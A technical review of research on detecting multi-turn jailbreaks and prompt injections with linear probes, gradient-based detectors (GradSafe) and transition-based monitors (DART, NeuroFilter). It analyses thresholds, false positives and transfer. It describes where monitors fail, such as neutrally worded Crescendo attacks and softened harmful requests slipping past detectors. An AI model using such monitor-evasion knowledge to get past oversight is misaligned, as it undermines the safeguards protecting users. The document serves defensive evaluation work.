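The two linear probes perform nearly identically on short prompts, but on conversations the mean-pooled probe misses most attacks and the moving-average probe flags most benign discussions of security. They are the same kind of probe, trained in the same way, so someone who tested only one of them, and only on attacks, might conclude that its direction doesn't transfer if it was the mean-pooled probe, or that it transfers very well if it was the moving-average probe.

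The multi-turn rates come from only 320 test conversations (Appendix B). The appendix does not divide them into attacks and hard negatives, but the published percentages fit 259 attacks and 61 hard negatives. On those counts, the 95% intervals for the mean-pooled probe are about 57–69% for missed attacks and 4–18% for flagged hard negatives. For the moving-average probe, they are 3–9% and 63–85%. These differences are far too large to be sampling error. However, the mean-pooled probe flagged 5 hard negatives and the selected probe flagged 7, and that difference means very little. The intervals also treat the conversations as independent, but synthetic conversations from one source may resemble each other.

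Whether the moving average improved the probe or only made it more trigger-happy is harder to tell, since the paper doesn't report AUROC on these conversations. For bell curves of equal spread, as before, a miss rate $m$ and a false positive rate $f$ imply a separation of

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(1-m)-\Phi^{-1}(f).$$

This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 for the mean and 0.74 for the moving average. So the moving average missed fewer attacks mostly by raising more false alarms, and the mean-pooled probe could probably have caught many more attacks with a lower threshold, while wrongly flagging a similar number of hard negatives. The selected probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 0.92.

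These estimates are rough. The team also reports results from an earlier version of the threshold rule, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that version, the mean-pooled probe missed 93.44% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 3.28% of the hard negatives, while the moving-average probe missed 13.13% and flagged 67.21%. The same calculation gives 0.59 and 0.68 for these results. Neither set of results suggests that either linear probe separates attacks from hard negatives well. The mean-pooled probe's miss rate was 63% with a weight of 5 and 93% with a weight of 1, so a reported miss rate depends heavily on how researchers weight the two errors.

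For very long prompts, the team placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of code, and compared them with ordinary coding requests padded in the same way. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The mean-pooled probe missed 99.13% of the attacks and flagged 0.5% of the benign prompts, while the moving average missed 1.73% and flagged 13.55%. The implied AUROC rises from about 0.56 to 0.99, so the moving average recovered a signal that was lost in the mean. Its false positive rate was still higher than the roughly 1% on short prompts, as expected when the score is a maximum over many windows. But the increase was much smaller than it would be if the windows were independent, since 90 independent windows with a 1.01% false positive rate each would give a combined rate of 60%.

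Differences in the benign texts probably explain much of the gap between these two results. In the long prompts, the probe has to pick out an attack from unrelated code, and taking the maximum score works well for that. In the multi-turn test, both classes discuss security at length, so the benign conversations also contain many high-scoring passages.

Length alone doesn't explain the remaining multi-turn errors either. An ordinary attention probe without windows missed 87.88% of the long attacks and 35.91% of the multi-turn ones. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced the miss rate to 1.34% on long attacks, but only to 29.34% on multi-turn ones. The selected probe, trained without long prompts, missed only 3.03% of the long attacks but about a quarter of the multi-turn ones. Some multi-turn attacks may be hard for any detector, since the prompted language models missed 14% to 27%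 of them.

The attention probes' advantage over the linear ones isn't necessarily due to pooling either. The attention probes also transform each activation with a neural network, and the team suspects that it tuned its linear baseline poorly. On a separate set of classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes the gap to training settings meant for much larger probes. The linear probes' weak separation in dialogue may therefore be partly due to how the team trained them.

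### Training a probe on whole-exchange labels

It makes sense to train a probe for the moving average or maximum that the filter will use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe runs on the user's input and the model's response while the model is still writing, so it must score every token. But each training label applies to the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may start with a long harmless stretch.

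If training gives every token its exchange's label, a harmless opening shared by one harmful and one harmless exchange gets both labels. The ordinary loss then pushes the opening's predicted probability of harm towards 50% instead of zero.

The team makes two changes. During training, it first averages the scores over the last $M=16$ tokens,

$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w\cdot x_{t-k}+b\right),$$

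so that one odd token can't dominate. It then weights the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently judges that position to be:

$$L=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team used $\tau=1$.

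For example, a harmful exchange might have 100 positions in its harmless beginning that score −4 and 20 later positions that score +4. With equal weights, the average loss is 3.35, almost all of it from the beginning, so training would push those scores up even though they are correct. With the new weights, the beginning gets only 0.17% of the weight and the loss is 0.025, so the probe can score the beginning as harmless until later text makes the exchange harmful.

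Because the weights always add up to 1, the loss on a harmful exchange stays high if every position scores low, until training raises at least some of the scores. On a harmless exchange, a single high score is enough to make the loss high. If one position out of 120 scores +4 and the rest score −4, the loss is 3.86, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. This heavy penalty makes sense for a filter that stops the response at the first flag, because one false alarm is enough to block a harmless answer.

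For evaluation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each of the two training changes lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter and much longer windows did worse.

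The team also tried training on the highest score so far, which seems closer to how the filter operates. This did worse than the weighted loss, even when training introduced the maximum gradually. This may be because the loss then adjusts only the highest-scoring position, so the probe learns little from the others.

Some of the probe's performance came from reading the activations of all layers at once. With that input, the attack success rate against it was about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The probe was also trained on exchanges rather than isolated prompts, and the team doesn't report results by number of turns. These ablations support using smoothing and weighting to train a streaming detector, but they don't show how much the same changes would help a single-turn probe in a long dialogue.

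When it used all layers, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and needed almost no extra compute. Both had a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

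## Benign conversations and the decision threshold

A probe's false positive rate depends on which harmless texts it is tested on. The same probe can have a low rate on recipes and a high one on questions about computer security. AUROC also depends on the choice of harmless texts, because it compares the probe's scores on them with its scores on harmful ones. That choice can determine whether a probe trained on single prompts appears to work in dialogue.

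Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, distinguish reference data $R$, which determine a detector's scores, from calibration data $C$, the harmless texts that determine its threshold. To flag a share $\alpha$ of harmless inputs, they set

$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R):x\in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $\alpha$ of $C$ exceeds. They trained a linear probe on Llama 2 7B with 800 harmless and 800 malicious single prompts, then set its threshold to flag 5% of the curated instructions in Dolly. On harmless messages from real users in ToxicChat, the same threshold flagged 19.8%. The probe hadn't changed, and there were no conversations involved.

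*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with whole dialogues. Its detector, GradSafe, is closely analogous to a linear probe but reads gradients instead of activations.

### How GradSafe scores a text

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *GradSafe*. They append "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model had begun to comply, and compute the model's loss on that word, which is high when the model assigns it a low probability. The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to each of the model's parameters. On some parameters, harmful prompts produce similar gradients and harmless prompts produce different ones.

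To find those parameters, the team cuts the gradients into about 2.5 million slices, which are the rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. It keeps the slices on which two harmful reference prompts agree with each other and differ from two harmless ones. The mean gradient of the harmful prompts then serves as a fixed reference. Sheta and colleagues write the score as

$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}L(x),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

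where $\theta_S$ are the selected parameters, $L(x)$ is the loss on "Sure" after the text $x$, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the reference.

Like a linear probe, GradSafe compares a vector computed from the input with one that researchers fixed in advance using single prompts. But its score may reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Xie and colleagues tested it on XSTest and found an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.936 with the chat version of Llama 2. With the pretrained version, which has had no safety training, the area fell to 0.574, compared with 0.44 for guessing.

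### Synthetic and real conversations

Sheta and colleagues ran GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 537 human-written attacks in the MHJ dataset and two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first set, 183 conversations on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The second set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the attacks in number of user turns.

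To score a conversation with user messages $h_1,\dots,h_m$, the team joined $W$ consecutive messages into one text and scored it on its own. They moved this window along one message at a time and took the highest score:

$$S_W=\max_{1\le t\le m} S\big(h_{\max(1,\,t-W+1)},\dots,h_t\big).$$

With three-message windows, AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic and 0.76 when they were real. The attacks and their scores were identical in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the harmless conversations.

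The threshold performed even worse. The team tuned it on the synthetic set, where it flagged 8.74% of the harmless conversations, but it flagged 90.85% of those in WildChat. The published figures imply that it caught about 525 of the 537 attacks, or 98%, so this filter would flag nearly everything in real traffic.

The false positives are partly due to how the team chose the threshold. They maximised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a set in which three quarters of the conversations were attacks. With that mix, missing attacks lowers F1 more than flagging harmless conversations does, which favours a low threshold. Setting a new threshold on WildChat would fix the false positives but not the detection rate. With 10% of WildChat flagged, three-message windows caught 40% of the attacks and one-message windows 50.84%.

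WildChat may also make the detector look somewhat worse than it is. In a manual check, the team found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests among the supposedly harmless conversations, and kept them because real traffic contains them. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the set consists of unlabelled attacks that score like the labelled ones. The measured AUROC is then $(1-\varepsilon)A+0.5\,\varepsilon$, where $A$ is the value for a clean set. If $\varepsilon$ were 10%, a measured 0.76 would correspond to 0.79 on a clean set, so mislabelling on that scale would explain little of the fall from 0.98.

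### More history and lower scores

The next table gives AUROC against WildChat for different window sizes. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful automated attacks on Llama.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
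| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, GradSafe did best on human attacks when it scored each message separately, but its AUROC was still only 0.81. Conversation history can't explain this, because the model processed each message without the earlier ones. The detector confuses attacks with ordinary traffic even when it scores single messages.

Sheta and colleagues attribute the further decline to dilution. In their account, only a few messages in an attack carry an unsafe cue, and every harmless message joined to them turns the gradient further from the reference. As a rough sketch, let the unsafe message contribute a vector of length 1 along the reference, and let each of $k$ harmless messages add a vector of length 1 at right angles to it and to one another. The score is then

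$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}},$$

which is 0.58 with two harmless messages and 0.38 with six. (Real gradients don't add up message by message, because there is only one loss on one "Sure".)

The results for long conversations only partly fit the dilution account. In conversations with seven or more user turns, one-message windows reached 0.86 and full-history scoring reached 0.74. Dilution should hurt full-history scoring most in these conversations, but full-history scoring also reached 0.74 across all lengths. The gap is wider in long conversations because one-message windows do better there.

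The Qwen results are a bigger problem for the dilution account. Qwen's AUROC was near chance throughout, and full-history scoring did best instead of worst. The team concludes that dilution doesn't explain these results. If extra harmless text generally weakened the unsafe gradient, both models should have shown the same ordering. However, Qwen's signal was so weak that there was little to dilute, and the confidence intervals for one-message and full-history scoring overlap. Dilution could still occur in Llama. The threshold tuned on Llama's synthetic set also failed on Qwen, as one might expect with a different model.

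The short windows may also do better because they resemble the single prompts used to build the reference. The team tested this by building a reference from multi-turn examples, and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75. But with only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, each AUROC had a standard error of about 0.07, so this pilot could easily have missed a real improvement.

Two other remedies failed in larger tests. Subtracting a baseline computed from the context, or normalising by one, lowered AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72 on the full data. Estimating and removing the directions typical of harmless conversations lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70, with 120 conversations per class. The team infers that harmless and unsafe gradients share directions, so removing the harmless directions also removes some of the unsafe gradient.

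### Crescendo without the assistant's replies

A 70-billion-parameter attacker model generated the Crescendo attacks for 200 harmful objectives, with at most ten turns each. It succeeded on 149, averaging 3.1 user turns. The other 51 runs crashed when the attacker's prompt exceeded a length limit, so the sample contains no completed failures and probably favours short attacks.

GradSafe distinguished these attacks from ordinary conversations no better than chance with one-message windows, and ranked them well below ordinary conversations in harmfulness with three-message windows. This happened even though the attacker hadn't tried to evade GradSafe. The team read the conversations and found that the attacker's questions were formal and neutral and rarely stated the harmful goal, while the unsafe content appeared in the model's replies.

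The detector never saw those replies. Sheta and colleagues wanted a filter that acts before the model answers, because users may copy a harmful answer before a later check can block it, and an AI agent's answer can trigger irreversible actions. This is a good reason to leave out the upcoming reply, but it doesn't apply to earlier replies, which already exist when the user sends the next message. A linear probe at the end of the final turn could access them through attention, so it might detect Crescendo attacks that GradSafe missed here.

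The low scores may also reflect how the attacks were selected, since all 149 had gotten Llama to comply. If GradSafe partly measures the model's tendency to refuse, low scores for these attacks are unsurprising and are weaker evidence about whether Llama represents the requests as harmful.

### Length, topic and tone

A detector can also separate attacks from harmless conversations by their length. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe an extreme case in CoSafe, a multi-turn safety dataset. In the version they examined, every attack they used has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.

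Taking the maximum over turns can exploit length even when the scores contain no information about harm. Suppose every turn's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Among all the turns of two conversations, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so a conversation with $m$ turns outranks one with $n$ turns with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

Eight-turn attacks would outrank two-turn harmless conversations 80% of the time. Matching the distribution of conversation lengths across the two classes removes this advantage and gives an AUROC of 0.5.

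Most of the 183 synthetic conversations had only two turns, so length probably helped GradSafe there. This benefit can't have come mainly from taking the maximum score across turns, because full-history scoring gives each conversation a single score and also reached 0.98 on that set. The WildChat sample removes the length advantage for the human attacks, but nobody matched its length to the shorter Crescendo attacks. If the scores were uninformative, a three-turn attack would outrank a seven-turn harmless conversation only 30% of the time, so length may partly explain the below-chance result. But full-history scoring did just as poorly, at 0.32.

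Linear probes can rely on similar cues. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in text an AI agent reads. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the hidden instruction. In applications seen during training, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and at the default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

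Topic is harder to match than length. For each attack, *SafeDream* (2026) used GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on the topic of the attack's first message, with a similar number of turns. The paper argues that only the gradual erosion of safety distinguishes the two. But different systems wrote the attacks and the harmless conversations, so style could still distinguish them. *SafeDream* also regenerated any harmless conversation in which at least one of three classifiers flagged a turn, which removes the cases most likely to cause false positives.

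Tone could account for much of the pattern in GradSafe's results. With three-message windows, human attacks scored far above harmless conversations written by Gemini (0.98) and moderately above harmless conversations written by people (0.76), while attacks written by a model scored below those same human conversations (0.31). If GradSafe scored rough, emotional or provocative human writing higher than polished model output, that would produce the 0.98 and the 0.31. It would less easily explain the 0.76, since people wrote both sets of conversations, so GradSafe probably detects something else as well. Comparing the Crescendo attacks with Gemini's harmless conversations would help settle this, because models wrote both.

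The results for different tactics also suggest that GradSafe responds to style. On human attacks, one-message windows had their lowest AUROC, 0.76, on direct requests and their highest, about 0.90, on injection and request framing. A detector of harmful content should do best on direct requests.

### When attacks are rare

Even a threshold that works as intended on real traffic can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful, the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

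$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags and FPR is the false positive rate. GradSafe's best setting on WildChat had a TPR of 50.84% at an FPR of 10%. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the detector would flag 508 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.5% of the flags would be correct.

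The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumed rate of malicious queries. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful behaviour, puts that rate at roughly 8% of real-world use, based on data from ToxicChat and WildChat. At that rate, 31% of GradSafe's flags would be correct. For a service with few attackers, the share would be closer to the first figure. The detector misses half of the attacks at either rate.

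For half of the flags to be correct at one attack in 1,000 conversations, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05% without lowering the detection rate. A sample of 2,000 harmless conversations is too small to confirm such a rate, because it would be expected to produce only one false alarm. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate would be 0.15%, so three quarters of its flags could still be wrong.

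How much these false positives matter depends on what happens to flagged conversations. Blocking 10% of harmless conversations would make a chatbot unusable. But Kale and Vishwanath describe deployments in which a first filter that uses little compute passes only suspicious text to a slower check. Sending 10% of harmless conversations to the slower check might be practical, although it couldn't catch attacks that the first filter missed.

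### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

Ordinary traffic is the right data for setting a threshold because it shows how often a filter will wrongly flag benign conversations in use. It's less useful for finding out what a probe has learned, because a probe that flags every mention of weapons or hacking can still have a low false positive rate if few users discuss them. Hard negatives reveal this problem, but the false positive rate on them doesn't predict how many users a filter will affect. The Gemini probe, for example, flagged 1% of ordinary prompts and 75% of multi-turn hard negatives.

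A single false positive rate hides the difference between ordinary conversations and harmless ones that resemble attacks. Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 40% of harmless ones about computer security. If the security conversations make up 2% of traffic, the overall rate is 1.8%. If they make up half of the harmless examples in a benchmark, it is 20.5%. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* uses a mixed set of 8,182 safe conversations, which includes WildChat, UltraChat and synthetic hard negatives that copy the escalation, topic shifts and length of attacks. A false positive rate for the whole set would depend partly on how many of each the researchers included.

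Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect for a detector that reads an agent's tool calls. The detector's AUROC was 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions and a threshold fixed on training data, only 7.6% of its flags were correct. Changing only the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions varied that figure from 3.9% to 11.7%.

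Ordinary traffic also differs from one service to another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven detectors, including a linear probe, to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations, those thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Karne then reset them to flag 1% of LMSYS and tested them on 344 harmful requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The linear probe missed 270 of these with the WildChat threshold and 326 with the LMSYS threshold. These tests used single messages, but they suggest that even a threshold set on real conversations may need resetting for each service.

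Hard negatives can also cause trouble as training data. Karne fine-tuned a text classifier on harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts, and it caught 42% of the indirectly worded requests that the model would answer. When Karne added hard negatives from OR-Bench to the training data, it caught 3.5%. Karne concludes that the classifier had learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harmlessness. Training on the harmful requests at several levels of explicitness, along with harmless requests reworded in the same way, prevented this. The classifier then caught 91%, even with the OR-Bench examples included.

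## Whether fitting probes to conversations repairs them

A probe that fails on dialogue may only need different training data, so several teams have fitted detectors to conversations instead of single prompts. These detectors work well on new conversations from the sources they trained on, but that is the easiest test. A filter also has to catch attacks from programs not represented in its training data and avoid flagging ordinary users. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini probes partly on multi-turn data, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn reference that Sheta and colleagues built for GradSafe didn't help, though their pilot was small.

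Three newer detectors also change the probe's input. They use the difference in activations from one turn to the next, on the theory that an attack made of harmless-looking steps still shifts activations in a recognisable way.

### Scoring the change between turns

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DART, a detector that monitors AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a terminal or a database. DART divides everything the agent reads into segments. Each segment is a user message, a tool's output or a retrieved document, plus whatever the agent wrote since the previous segment.

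After each segment, DART reads the last token's activation at one fixed layer. Let $h_0$ be the activation after the system prompt alone and $h_{i+1}$ the activation after segment $i$. The transition that segment $i$ causes is

$$\delta_i=h_{i+1}-h_i .$$

The team fits a difference of means, as for a single-turn probe, but over transitions. With $\bar\delta^+$ for the mean transition in harmful runs and $\bar\delta^-$ for the mean in benign runs, the contrastive direction is

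$$w=\bar\delta^{+}-\bar\delta^{-}.$$

DART then removes some components from $w$ to get a direction $u$, scores each transition as $r_i=\delta_i\cdot u$, and keeps a running total. It flags the run as soon as the total passes a threshold, which the team sets so that DART flags 10% of benign calibration runs. The agent then receives a written warning that quotes the highest-scoring segment.

### The running total is an ordinary linear probe

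The team presents the running total as a way to accumulate evidence over many permissible steps. But when DART adds up the transitions, every activation between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t}(h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u .$$

With three segments, for example, $(h_1-h_0)+(h_2-h_1)+(h_3-h_2)=h_3-h_0$. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and the paper derives it too. The condition $A_t>\tau$ is therefore the same as

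$$u\cdot h_{t+1}+b>0,\qquad b=-\tau-u\cdot h_0 .$$

Since $h_0$ depends only on the system prompt, $b$ is constant for any given agent. DART is therefore a linear probe on the current activation at every point in the conversation, and adding up transitions gives it no information about earlier turns that the current activation lacks.

Fitting to transitions may not change much either. Suppose that every run has $n$ segments and the same system prompt, and that the fit uses all the transitions. The transitions of each run again add up to its last activation minus $h_0$, so

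$$w=\frac1n\left(\bar h^{+}_{\text{end}}-\bar h^{-}_{\text{end}}\right).$$

This is the usual difference of means over final activations, divided by a constant. The two directions differ only when runs vary in length or when the fit leaves out some transitions.

The paper reports an advantage for transitions over activations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the team held out each of four groups of tasks in turn for testing. AUROC averaged 0.925 with transitions and 0.884 with activations. But this experiment apparently scored each transition separately and took the highest score, so the subtraction removed whatever earlier segments had contributed. The running total adds those contributions back.

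So any improvement DART makes over a single-turn probe has to come from the examples used to fit the direction, from the components that the team removes, or from flagging a run by its highest score. This last pooling rule keeps a run flagged if it moves towards harm and then back, even though its current score has returned to normal.

### Removing the drift of ordinary runs

The removal step matters most. A difference of means separates harmful transitions from benign ones, but it doesn't guarantee that benign transitions score zero. If they score slightly below zero, the running total falls as they accumulate.

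Suppose an ordinary segment scores −6 and an injected malicious one scores +10. Three ordinary segments followed by an injection give running totals of −6, −12, −18 and −8, while four ordinary segments give −6, −12, −18 and −24. The highest total is −6 in both runs, so DART can't distinguish them, although the injected segment scores 16 points above an ordinary one. If ordinary segments scored 0 and the injection 16, the highest total would be 16 with the injection and 0 without it.

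To prevent this, the team first removes from $w$ its component along the benign mean:

$$u=w-(w\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b,\qquad \hat b=\frac{\bar\delta^-}{\lVert\bar\delta^-\rVert}.$$

The average benign transition now scores zero, but scores in individual runs can still drift from zero. The method therefore also removes the directions in which benign transitions vary most (the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). All of this happens when the probe is fitted and adds no computation later.

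The team tested the plain and denoised directions on two benchmarks. In ASEval, an attacker plants malicious instructions in an otherwise benign run. An average run has 6.7 segments, of which about 1.8 (26%) are injected. In MT-AgentRisk, the attacker splits a harmful task into user messages that are each permissible, so every turn advances the attack. The table lists results for the plain direction first, then the denoised one.

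| Model | ASEval, AUROC | ASEval, attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk, benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 / 0.96 | 33% / 78% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.90 | 25% / 75% | 12% / 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.60 / 0.98 | 7% / 75% | 15% / 5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.57 / 0.95 | 12% / 85% | 35% / 17% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.71 / 0.94 | 40% / 60% | 28% / 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.65 / 0.94 | 10% / 78% | 30% / 17% |

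On MT-AgentRisk, both directions had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and caught every attack, so denoising could help only by reducing false alarms. The results differ between the benchmarks because of how much of each run is harmful. A little benign drift hardly matters when every turn raises the total, but when three quarters of the segments are ordinary, their drift can outweigh the injection.

The team's diagnostics support this explanation. In one set of ASEval runs, the plain direction gave benign segments an average score of −6.0 with Qwen3 8B and −28.1 with Qwen3 32B, and the running total peaked on the opening segment in all 40 harmful runs for each model. Denoising moved the peak to the injection or later. It also made the probe slightly worse at recognising single injected segments, with AUROC falling from 0.83 to 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, so the improvement came from reducing the effect of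 the other segments.

The components it removed are fairly easy to interpret. The benign mean mostly reflects how far into the run a segment comes, and the next directions mostly separate tool outputs from user messages and one tool from another. Removing the benign mean alone raised AUROC for Qwen3 8B only from 0.71 to 0.75 and left 20% of benign runs flagged. Removing one more direction raised AUROC to 0.91 and eliminated the false alarms.

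These results are also relevant to single-turn probes. The plain direction was also fitted to agent runs but still ranked them poorly on ASEval, so fitting a probe to the right kind of data wasn't enough. The removal step needs only benign conversations, so one could apply it to a harmfulness direction fitted to single prompts, without any multi-turn attacks. The DART team didn't try this, and it might not work, since Sheta and colleagues found that removing benign directions made GradSafe worse.

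The team also used small samples, fitting each direction to 30 harmful and 30 benign runs and testing it on 40 of each. The denoised direction flagged no benign ASEval run for any model, but zero false alarms in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Some harmful runs were also caught by luck, since 13% to 16% of flagged ASEval runs crossed the threshold before the first injected segment, when everything was still benign.

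### Conversations without tools

Most of this evidence comes from agent tasks, where tool outputs account for much of the drift that denoising removes. Ordinary chats have no tool outputs, so the team assembled a conversational test, ActorBreaker, from public data. It contains 600 ActorAttack conversations, which average five user turns, and benign conversations that each share a topic and a real or fictional "actor" with an attack.

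The plain direction detected 92% to 100% of successful attacks on five models while flagging 7% to 15% of benign conversations. On Qwen3 30B-A3B, it detected only 14% of successful attacks. In the two models where the team reports the drift, benign turns already scored slightly above zero, so the team left the direction unchanged. The improvement on ASEval may therefore not occur in ordinary chat.

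The team fitted separate directions for MT-AgentRisk, ASEval and ActorBreaker but reports no test of a direction fitted to one on another. The closest test is the AgentDojo experiment, where the direction transferred to new tasks but the type of attack stayed the same.

### NeuroFilter and activation velocity

*NeuroFilter* uses nearly the same method for privacy. Its main benchmark gives an agent a patient's record and has an insurance agent ask about it. Questions about the latest hospital visit are allowed, and questions about other medical history aren't. The paper calls the change in activation from one turn to the next the activation velocity, fits a logistic regression to these velocities, and adds up the scores:

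$$C_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}v_k\cdot w_{\text{vel}},\qquad v_k=a_k-a_{k-1},$$

where $a_k$ is the activation after turn $k$. This sum telescopes as well, so $C_t$ is a linear probe on the current activation minus a constant. The paper acknowledges that the total doesn't retain the path.

An appendix checks this directly by comparing the velocity probe with one fitted to the total displacement at each turn, $a_t-a_0$. When applied, both probes multiply the same displacement by a fixed vector, so they can differ only in their learned weights. They performed similarly. The velocity probe wrongly flagged one benign conversation and caught all the Crescendo attacks. The displacement probe made no mistakes on the type of attack it was trained on but missed two Crescendo attacks. The paper treats this result as preliminary, and so few errors make any difference hard to detect.

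*NeuroFilter* also reports results for both single prompts and conversations. On single prompts, its probes classified close to 100% of the insurance questions correctly in all but the earliest layers. On conversations, the velocity probes for Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B exceeded 95% accuracy from the second turn on, across ten random splits of the data. The paper says that static probes don't carry over directly to conversations, but it gives no score for a single-turn probe on the same conversations, so the size of the velocity probes' improvement is unknown.

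It does test attacks that the probe hadn't seen, which few other papers do. The training attacks came from the privacy benchmark's own method, and the new ones came from Crescendo, GOAT and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, each running live against an agent with the probe installed. The probe's direction transferred to the new attacks better than its threshold did. With a threshold chosen by cross-validation on the original attacks, the probe flagged no benign conversations but was slower to catch the new attacks, taking up to seven turns in GPT-OSS 20B. With a threshold of zero, it flagged every Crescendo and GOAT attack within five turns, but also one benign conversation.

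This is good evidence that the probe transfers to a new attack strategy, but the new attacks targeted the same private information in the same scenario. GPT-4o mini also wrote the messages for both the training attacks and the new ones, so the probe was not tested on messages from a different author.

Mosaic attacks, in which every question is harmless alone, were harder to detect. The benchmark covers many kinds of harm, and the paper used 450 attacks and 450 benign conversations. Accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% in all six models. The paper's tentative explanation is that one direction fits such varied goals poorly, and it suggests training a separate probe for each.

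The type of harm also affects how well a probe transfers. In another experiment, a general harmfulness probe trained on single prompts from WildJailbreak never exceeded 65% accuracy on single-turn privacy questions. Even the directions for two privacy scenarios, insurance claims and meeting schedules, were almost at right angles in Qwen 2.5 32B. A single-turn harmfulness probe would therefore presumably miss a multi-turn privacy attack even if the conversation format had no effect on the model's activations.

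### Path length and the number of turns

A detector can use the route of a conversation if it measures the length of each step and then adds the lengths. For example, a conversation that moves one unit away from its starting point and then one unit back has a displacement of zero but a path length of two.

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, builds a detector on this idea. Let $v_t$ be the activation at the end of user turn $t$, and $\Delta_t=v_t-v_{t-1}$. The detector takes $v_t$ itself and five further numbers:

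- the length of the latest step, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$
- the cosine similarity between $v_t$ and $v_{t-1}$
- the total path length, $C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$
- the change in step length, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert-\lVert\Delta_{t-1}\rVert$
- the average step length, $C_t/(t-1)$

A classifier made of 300 decision trees combines them, so the method is not a linear probe. It flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

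Kulkarni argues that an attacker has to build trust, change course and then escalate, and that each change moves the activation. Attacks should therefore have longer paths, whatever their direction. With Gemma 3 27B on 797 synthetic conversations, adding the five numbers as features raised the share of attacks detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% of benign conversations flagged. The version without them was also trained on conversations, so the comparison measures the value of the extra features but does not test single-turn probes.

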